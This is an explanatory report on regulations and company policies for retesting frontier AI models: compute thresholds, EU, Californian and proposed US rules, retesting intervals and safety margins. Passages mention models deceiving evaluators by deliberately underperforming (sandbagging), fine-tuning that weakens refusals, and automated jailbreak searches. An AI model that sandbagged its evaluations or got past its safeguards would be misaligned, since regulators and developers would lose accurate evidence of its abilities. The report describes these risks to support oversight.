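# Continuous monitoring and testing requirements for AI systems that exceed risk thresholds

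## Which AI systems are covered and what changes when they pass a threshold

Several laws and voluntary agreements place extra duties on an AI developer once one of its models passes a threshold. The threshold is most often an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers usually call models above it frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Some duties, such as publishing a report on the new model, end on the day of release. The others continue for as long as the model is in use and require the developer to retest the model, monitor how people use it, report serious failures to an authority, and act on the findings, which can mean strengthening safeguards, delaying a release or withdrawing the model.

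The European Union, California and South Korea have rules in force for AI systems that exceed risk thresholds. New York's rules start on 1 January 2027, and members of the US Congress have proposed three bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the American and European regimes are converging on how to govern, for example on incident reporting, but diverging on what to govern. The same model can be subject to the full set of duties in Europe and to none in California.

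### Why one test before release is not enough

In a pre-release test, a small team with a deadline examines one version of a model with the tools it has at the time. After release, the model and its tools change, and more people use it over a longer period.

Developers keep changing their models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to bring frontier AI under federal oversight, defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Its three examples are letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the model), and adding new features. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it. New features can be as consequential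 as a web browser or a way to run code.

Testers also get better at elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability, and scores depend on it a good deal. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gave separate low-elicitation and high-elicitation forecasts for three benchmarks covering software repair, hacking and AI research. The high-elicitation forecasts allow for people optimising the prompts, the tools and the scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it work in steps. A pre-release score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, because it shows only what one team managed to get out of the model by one date.

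How far tests understate a model's abilities depends partly on how much access the testers have. An online commentary on Anthropic's 2024 model, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that the UK's AI safety institute had only shallow access to it before release, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside groups turn safety filters down or off. The commentary argued that it would not be surprising if testers with shallow access missed a dangerous ability that users later found, since users have far more time and can use techniques invented after the release. That is conjecture about one release, but users have more time than pre-release testers for every model.

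A model can do harm before its release, because developers use it inside the company first. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, note that California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risk they find in internal use. A duty limited to a pre-release test would not cover this period.

### The two meanings of "threshold"

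A statutory threshold is a fact about a model or its developer that triggers legal duties. The usual threshold is based on compute. Another is based on the developer's revenue or spending on AI, and is meant to spare small firms. In the EU, an authority can also designate a particular model, which then becomes subject to the duties.

Safety researchers also use "threshold" for a level of danger, which they establish by testing and which is more clearly called a capability threshold. An April 2025 technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. Its example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test a model for that ability, testers might ask novices to simulate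 the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

Legislators decide when the law applies, but developers mostly set their own danger levels and are then legally bound by what they wrote. Under the July 2026 FRONTIER Act, a developer that passes the compute threshold and the financial tests would have to publish a safety framework, its written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. The framework must identify "risk thresholds" and explain how the developer assesses each frontier model against them. These thresholds must concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving one of several listed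 kinds of conduct. The developer decides which test score signals that risk.

A model can pass either threshold without passing the other. A very large model may not be good at anything dangerous, while a small one trained on the right biological data may be. Anyone judging compliance has to check which threshold a document refers to, because a model can be below the danger threshold and still be subject to every legal duty.

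### Counting training compute

For ordinary language models there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, which makes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then only that fraction counts.)

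Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2.4×10^25 operations. This is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 but less than a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in the American texts.

An inspector can also calculate the same figure from the hardware. Suppose the developer ran 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of that peak for 35 days, or about 3 million seconds. The total is 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3×10^6, again 2.4×10^25 operations. This calculation requires access to the data centre's records but no knowledge of the model. The thresholds in the laws refer to this total number of operations, whereas CSIS expands the usual abbreviation, FLOPs, as floating-point operations per second, which is a measure of a machine's speed.

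After pre-training a model on a mass of text, developers train it further, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. If this later training uses 8×10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.04×10^26, which puts the model above the American threshold too. The FRONTIER Act explicitly counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications together with the original run, and California's law does the same. A developer can therefore cross the threshold months after the first training run ended, without starting a new model, so it has to keep a running total of the operations used.

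The example is only 4% over the threshold, which is within the margin of error of most estimates. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either method of estimation and allow an error of 30%. They also count the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. The definitions in California's law and the July FRONTIER Act specify neither an estimation method nor a margin of error. The July bill also prints its figure as "10✖26", which literally means 260 rather than 10^26. A cautious developer at 9×10^25 would act as if it had crossed the threshold.

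### Notification, rebuttal and designation in the EU

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, if the model has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider, meaning the developer who puts the model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will be met. Developers plan their compute before a large training run, so they usually learn this in advance, and the notice can arrive before the model exists.

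With its notice, the provider may submit arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties no longer apply, which Kodama and Chen call a waiver. If the Commission rejects them, the model stays in the category. A provider without a waiver must meet the extra duties.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It bases the decision on factors such as the size and quality of the training data, results on capability tests, and reach. The Act presumes high reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A provider can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation.

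These duties apply only to models on the EU market. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, California's law applies to any developer who has trained, or begun to train, a model above its threshold.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model at 2.4×10^25 operations, a third is 8×10^24. A company that took the model at that point and did the later 8×10^25 operations of training itself would use ten times that amount and take on the systemic-risk duties for the resulting model. A customer who fine-tunes the model with 10^22 operations takes on none of these duties, and the original provider keeps its duties for the original model. Because removing a model's refusals takes very little compute, the rule can miss dangerous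 modifications.

The American texts contain no such fraction. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute from the original run together with whatever "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Under that wording, a company that adds 8×10^25 to someone else's 2.4×10^25 has trained a frontier model. The wording is much less clear about whether a company that adds a trivial amount to a model already over the threshold has also trained one. The bill would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment, but its definition of that term concerns changes in deployment, while the compute clause uses the term for training.

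### Size tests in the American texts

California's SB 53 requires every developer with a model above 10^26 operations to report safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million in response to opposition and, in the same round of amendments, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

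The July FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and it measures size over the preceding 36 months, checked on the first day of each month:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. It publishes a report with each new or substantially modified model and reports critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. It adds a safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration with the government.
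- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed independent verification organization to assess its risk management continuously.

Revenue of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, a small fraction of California's figure, so membership in the middle tier depends almost entirely on the spending test. But a developer has to meet both tests. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a forum post about an earlier draft bill, points out that a revenue test exempts a large developer with nothing to sell yet, such as Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence. The July text would do the same. A company that spent $12 billion over three years and took in $40 million would fall in the lowest tier, with no framework or audit required, however capable its models were.

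### The rules and their status in December 2026

None of the federal bills is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the original FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. Representative Lori Trahan has since put out a revised version without the Republican who co-led the first one (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 4 December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before release, on 3 December (press release carried by Targeted News Service). The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published an outline of it in November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and it is now a discussion draft.

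Illinois has followed California and New York with a similar bill, SB 315. The bill was awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with a federal draft.

The White House accord is not legally binding. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord applies to whoever signed it, so it needs no threshold. Even so, Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

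| Rule | Jurisdiction | Legal status, December 2026 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | In force; duties for these models since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 10^25 operations (a presumption), or designation |
| Code of Practice | European Union | Voluntary means of complying with the Act; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter | Same as the Act |
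| SB 53 | California | In force since 1 January 2026 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| RAISE Act | New York | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations and $500 million, as in California |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Passed by the legislature; awaiting signature at the time of Future of Privacy Forum's comparison | Definitions close to California's |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea | In force since 22 January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year | 10^26 operations, set by decree |
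| FRONTIER Act | United States | Bill; July version in committee, revised version since published | July version: 10^26 operations, then two size tiers |
| MONITOR Act | United States | Bill, announced 3 December 2026 | "Advanced" models, in the description by Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act | United States | Discussion draft | "Frontier" models; no figure in the November announcement |
| White House accord | United States | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 | None; six named companies |

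### How the thresholds change

A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford 10^26 operations, so the threshold covers firms it was never meant to cover. Training methods also improve, so a model below the threshold can do what once took a model above it. If developers needed a third as much compute each year for the same ability (a round figure, for illustration), an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1×10^25 in two years.

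The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the AI Act requires it to consider both algorithms and hardware. California has kept the decision with its legislature. Amendments to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, leaving only a yearly recommendation from the state's technology department. A 2025 bill in Congress was stricter about changes to the definition. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new one, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

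The July FRONTIER Act is unusual because it would let the Under Secretary increase the thresholds but not lower them. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms this limit. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and set them at the level that best captures the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking algorithmic progress into account. But algorithmic progress is a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the Under Secretary could not do.

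### Is compute a good trigger?

The strongest evidence against the American threshold of 10^26 operations came on 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that in training. The next day a LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quoted the further remark that many "used considerably less", and passed on a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning. A reply in the thread noted that the largest models could still have used more, since the statement covered only "most" of them.

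Anthropic has probably trained at least one model above the American threshold, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer under the American rules. In the passages of California's law that Kodama and Chen quote, however, the safety framework applies to the developer's "frontier models", and the incidents it must report are those "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". The July FRONTIER Act has the same structure. A Claude model trained with 6×10^25 operations is not a frontier model under either text, even if it was among the best in the world at release. Anthropic may well apply its framework to the model anyway, but California's law does not require it to. The EU's rules would cover the model, which is well above their threshold.

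The concern extends beyond domestic law to international agreements. Some proposals for such agreements rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If training one takes less computing power than people assumed, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough.

The other gap is the compute spent running a model. No regime in the table attaches duties to it, even though a model can often do more if it reasons for longer or if many copies work on a problem together, and neither adds to its training compute. The closest provision is one in the SAFE AI Act, quoted by Hashim and colleagues, under which a federal body could set bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log all the compute they use, with separate entries for research, serving customers and running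 models internally. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in research. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but they think further measures could reduce the error to about 6%. Such a log would at least give regulators a figure they now lack, on which they could base duties.

The alternatives also have problems. Developers can run a capability test only after training, and the result depends on how well testers elicit the model's capabilities. If the result also triggered the duty to test, every developer would have to run the test to find out whether it was required to. A revenue threshold would miss a well-funded laboratory that has no product. The newest candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories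 adopt common limits based partly on it. Kaplan thinks this measure is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. It also takes no account of reinforcement learning. In the worked example, later training uses 8×10^25 operations, more than three-quarters of the total, and if all of that were reinforcement learning, it would not change the loss figure.

Training compute can be estimated before a run starts and checked against the hardware, and a small company can easily see that it will never reach a compute threshold. Kaplan's figures weaken the case for the 10^26 threshold, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. It is therefore reasonable to use compute as a first filter to decide who must notify and test, and then use the test results to decide how strict the safeguards should be. The filter will miss some dangerous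 models, and the EU design is plainly better than the American ones at handling its errors. The EU threshold is ten times lower, a provider can contest a mistaken classification, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act have no equivalent of designation. The simplest fix would be to extend a covered developer's duties to every model it releases that matches the abilities of its frontier models, regardless of training compute.

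## How often to test again and what should trigger an extra test

Once a model exceeds a risk threshold, its developer needs a rule for when to test it again. The developer can test on a fixed schedule, such as every six months. It can test after a trigger, such as further training, a new tool, a wider release or an accident. Or it can run automated tests continuously and investigate when a score changes. The EU's rules use all three methods, and Anthropic has changed its own mix twice since 2023.

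### Calendar, triggers and continuous tests

A fixed testing interval is the easiest requirement to enforce, because an inspector only has to compare two dates. But the schedule doesn't depend on whether the model has changed. With a six-month interval, a developer must retest even an unchanged model, and a large change made in the second week can go untested until the sixth month.

Short intervals also produce worse tests. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, set a three-month testing interval. According to a review of the policy's first year, still on the policy page of Anthropic (2026), the latest round at that point finished three days late because the teams wanted more time for elicitation. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

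The time a proper test takes explains much of this. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A quarter has about 65 business days, so quarterly testing would occupy the testers for almost a third of the year, and half-yearly testing for about 15%.

Triggers tie tests to changes in the system, but they cause delays because the developer has to hold back an update until the testers have finished with it. Someone also has to log every change. Triggers miss much of what happens outside the company, such as when users discover a better way to prompt the model or another firm builds a tool for it. They also miss small improvements that add up. A developer could reasonably call an update minor if it improved an ability by 10%, but ten such updates would raise that ability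 to 2.6 times its original level.

Continuous automated tests close some of those gaps. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it relies on them more because advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and the tests have to keep up. Each run is inexpensive, but engineers have to build the tests and people have to investigate the alarms. If a developer tests one model daily for four risks, and each test gives a false alarm 1% of the time, the developer would get about 15 false alarms a year for that model alone.

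Automated tests also can't replace some studies, such as those in which novices work through the steps of a biological attack. They suit problems where a computer can score the result, such as the search for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Anthropic built an automated system for this search and compared it with its bug bounties, which reward outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met its goal of matching or beating the hundreds of bounty participants in October 2026, ahead of schedule. Anthropic assessed its own system, and the comparison concerned the filters against biological weapons, not the model's underlying abilities.

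A case from August 2026 shows the value of testing during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. The test results were a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at the critical level while it is still in development, so testing just before release would have been too late, and testing every six months would have caught the change in time only by luck.

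### How large a safety margin has to be

If an ability doubles every *d* months, then between two tests *T* months apart it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(T/d)

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose which experiments to run in AI research, and found that this efficiency doubles about every three months. At that rate (d = 3), it grows 4-fold over six months and 16-fold over twelve.

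A safety margin is the gap between the score at which the developer acts and the score at which the model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 and its score can double every three months. If the developer tests every six months, it has to act at 25, because a model that scores 26 could reach 104 before the next test. Quarterly tests would let it wait until 50, while yearly tests would require it to act at about 6, which for many abilities would mean acting on almost every model.

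Testing and strengthening safeguards also take time. If they take *L* months, the margin has to be 2^((T+L)/d). With six-monthly tests and one month of work, the margin is 2^(7/3), or about 5, so the developer has to act at 20. If the testers bring out only half of the model's real ability, the margin doubles and the developer has to act at 10.

The same formula gives the longest interval that a margin *m* can support:

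T = d × log₂(m) − L

With a fourfold margin, a three-month doubling time and one month of work, the longest safe interval between tests is five months. If the doubling time falls to two months, the longest safe interval falls to three. A legislature that writes "every six months" into a statute is therefore guessing at a rate of progress that may change.

One measure is a weak basis for such a guess. TasteVal's figure compares successive frontier models, and a model with fixed weights does not double its ability every three months. The formula therefore suits a duty that covers all of a developer's models better than a duty to retest one of them. The trend rests on eight research tasks and begins in December 2025, so a twelve-month projection is longer than the record behind it. Efficiency in choosing experiments may also have little to do with skill in biology, and doubling that efficiency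 does not necessarily double the danger.

Growth may not be smooth either. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The formula is best used to rule out intervals that are plainly too long, using the shortest doubling time among the abilities that matter.

The EU Code requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and for safeguards that people circumvent or disable. The developer must also consider how accurate similar past assessments were.

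Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. In its first-year review, the company admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not support confident predictions of that kind. It has since relied on informal estimates.

It can be hard to tell when a model has used up its margin, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. The policy's main test for this threshold is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The evaluation group METR examined the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the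 company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the July date, and an ability that doubles every three months grows about 2.4-fold in that time.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The test report for its newest model, dated the day before, put that model below the threshold but called the judgment uncertain. Acting on a forecast is another form of safety margin, which is useful when tests take months to settle.

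### What the EU Code requires

The Code separates light tests from full assessments. Signatories run the light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their safety framework. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or wider access to the model. It can also be a rise in inference compute (the compute used to run the model) or a change in affordances (such as the tools the model can use). The light tests can be fully automated and need not meet the Code's quality standards for evaluations. Because the Code doesn't set numerical values for trigger points, signatories can test on very different schedules and still comply.

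Signatories must also consider serious incidents and what they learn from monitoring the model after release. If the light tests or this other information raise concerns, signatories must widen the assessment or carry out a full one.

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each of them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It has to do this before it places the model on the market and again whenever its Model Report needs an update. The Model Report is the document in which the developer explains to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable. An update is due when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds, and the Code gives these examples:

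- One of the conditions that the developer named in advance as undermining its explanation has come true.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or developers have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
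- Testing methods have improved materially, or the earlier assessment has turned out to be inaccurate.

The best feature of this design is that developers must name in advance the conditions that would invalidate their safety arguments. If a developer argues that its model is safe because the model cannot run code, it has to tell the AI Office that the argument would no longer hold if the model could. If the developer later adds that ability, it will find it hard to call the change minor.

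A developer that deliberately changes a model already on the market must finish the full assessment and update the report before the change reaches customers. For the other triggers, the Code's only deadline is "a reasonable amount of time", which is vague for something like a near miss.

Besides responding to these triggers, the developer must also send the AI Office an updated report, based on a full assessment, at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. No update is required if the model has not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

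The triggers still apply under the exception for unchanged models. If researchers find a much better way to draw out the abilities of a model whose weights have stayed the same, the developer has to reassess it. A larger gap is that the six-month rule stops applying once a model is no longer among the developer's most capable, even if millions of people still use it.

The AI Office must have access to the first report by the time the model goes on the market, and to each update within five business days of the company's final approval. A developer can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

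Signatories must reassess the safety framework less often, every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that the framework or their compliance with it has weakened. They check whether they have followed it and whether it will suit the models they expect to have over the next 12 months. At the pace TasteVal reports, they would need to plan for a 16-fold rise in that time.

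### When an earlier assessment can stand in for a new one

Repeating every test is wasteful when a new model is a smaller or slightly altered version of one the developer has already assessed. The Code lets developers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies. It also gives larger exemptions to a "similarly safe or safer" model, which the developer compares with a reference model separately for each risk.

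A reference model must have passed a full assessment, with its report in the hands of the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must have detailed knowledge of it, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and must have no other grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
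- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially add to the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies for a risk needs no independent outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-month update. When a reference model loses its status, for example after an incident, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped, though the ordinary triggers may require it to act sooner.

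The rule is reasonable for small variants but has two weak points. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having had a full assessment under the Code. The Code is also unclear about whether a model that qualified by comparison can serve as the next reference. If it can, small increases can accumulate. Five successive gains of 5% compound to 28%, even though each comparison showed almost no difference.

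### How the companies schedule their tests

Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. A trigger based on compute leads to more frequent tests when compute grows faster. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it rises fourfold in 7.6 months. If it grows 81-fold a year, Anthropic's example of progress at twice that speed, it rises fourfold in 3.8 months.

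Anthropic removed that trigger when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly released models, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models through misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings or through automated research.

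Two events trigger an extra analysis between reports. The first is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. The second is a determination that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of the kinds just mentioned, after which the company has 30 days to publish the analysis.

Anthropic says it chose the longer cycle for thoroughness. It wants Risk Reports to stay valid for several months and to meet a higher standard than its system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models. The rewrite also reflects doubts about fixed rules. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that it cannot promise to follow, on its own, the recommendations it makes for the whole industry.

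The new schedule leaves more to Anthropic's judgment. An auditor with access to the training records could have checked a fourfold rise in compute, but Anthropic decides whether a model is "significantly more capable". The 30 days for internal models start only when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for that. A report can also describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. An internal model that enters use just after that date, and that Anthropic does not then judge significantly riskier, might go without a published analysis for about seven months.

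OpenAI has also moved away from a compute trigger. Its first *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023) called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Version 2 (2025) relies instead on two kinds of test. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes them as "scalable evaluations", which take few resources and are run often, and "deep dives", which are rigorous and less frequent. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but the framework sets no interval for repeating it.

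Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version mentioned regular tests but gave no figure. It added an alert threshold, a score meant to warn the company that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or change the alert threshold. These changes adjust the interval and the margin, which the formula above trades off against each other.

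### Minimum intervals across the rules

California's SB 53 sets no interval for testing. It requires large developers to review their safety framework once a year, and any retesting schedule in that framework becomes binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Kodama and Chen. According to its policy, Anthropic handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so its interval of three to six months is binding in California only if the company has also written it into the framework it uses to comply with SB 53. OpenAI also has a separate document for its regulatory duties, the Frontier Governance Framework.

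*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions outside the United States and China that host no frontier developer. As of 30 July 2026, only the EU among the twenty imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The other nineteen therefore had no binding duty to which a retesting interval could apply. Across the sample, only 22% of the provisions found were in binding law, and almost all the evaluation bodies lacked the power to act on their findings.

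Users in those countries may still benefit from the EU's timetable. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the Code sets the standard for its signatories worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different version for each market would cost too much. The argument is more convincing for testing than for paperwork, since test results are useful wherever the developer sells the same model.

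| Rule | Minimum interval | What triggers an extra test or report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: light tests | None; the developer chooses the trigger points | Time, compute, stage of development, access or new tools, as the developer decides |
| EU Code: full assessment and Model Report | 6 months, for the developer's most capable models on the market | A deliberate change (before it reaches the market); incidents, new uses or better test methods (within a reasonable time) |
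| EU Code: safety framework | 12 months | Reasonable grounds to doubt the framework or compliance with it |
| SB 53 (California) | 12 months for the framework; 3 months for internal-use summaries, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | A new or substantially modified model (report on release) |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill, July version) | 6 months for a report under the rules on independent verifiers; 12 months for the compliance audit | A new or substantially modified model (report on release) |
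| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | 3 to 6 months for the Risk Report | Release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model with significantly greater risks (within 30 days of that finding) |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | None; frequent automated tests and less frequent deep dives | New evidence about whether safeguards are sufficient |

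## What the repeated tests measure and how far to trust them

A developer can meet every testing deadline with tests that reveal little. The EU Code therefore sets standards for evaluation quality, while the American texts mostly leave quality to the developer or to later regulation.

### Quality standards in the EU and the United States

For the evaluations in a full assessment, Samwald and colleagues require "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

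- Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test itself. Testers can support it by running enough trials, keeping the test questions out of the training data and reading the transcripts.
- External validity means that the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. The developer can support it by documenting how the test setting differs from the real world.
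- Reproducibility means that another team with the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results.

Elicitation has to be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Testers must match the skill of the attackers in the scenario they are testing and give the model the tools it will have in expected use. They must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

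The Code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations, including design, debugging, running and analysis. Testers also need enough compute for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that lower scores. The team has to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications are a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, having developed a widely used test method, or three years of work in the field.

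California's SB 53 has no such standards. It requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer that promises weak tests and runs them has complied. The July FRONTIER Act would also let developers choose their tests, and the work of its licensed verifiers would depend partly on rules regulators write after enactment. The Code's wording is loose too, but it gives the AI Office grounds to reject a poor evaluation even if the developer carried it out as planned.

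### Threat scenario and model version

A round of retesting starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause the harm, with what skill, money and access, and against what target. The Code gives a precise example, although it concerns the theft of model weights. The attackers are comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who start without access to the target and spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

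A scenario can also define the danger level. OpenAI considers a model "critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. If a test plan names a benchmark but no attacker, nobody can say which score would be dangerous.

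The scenario also rules out some convenient tests. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, moved away from public hacking puzzles because they were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders do. Instead, it began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step.

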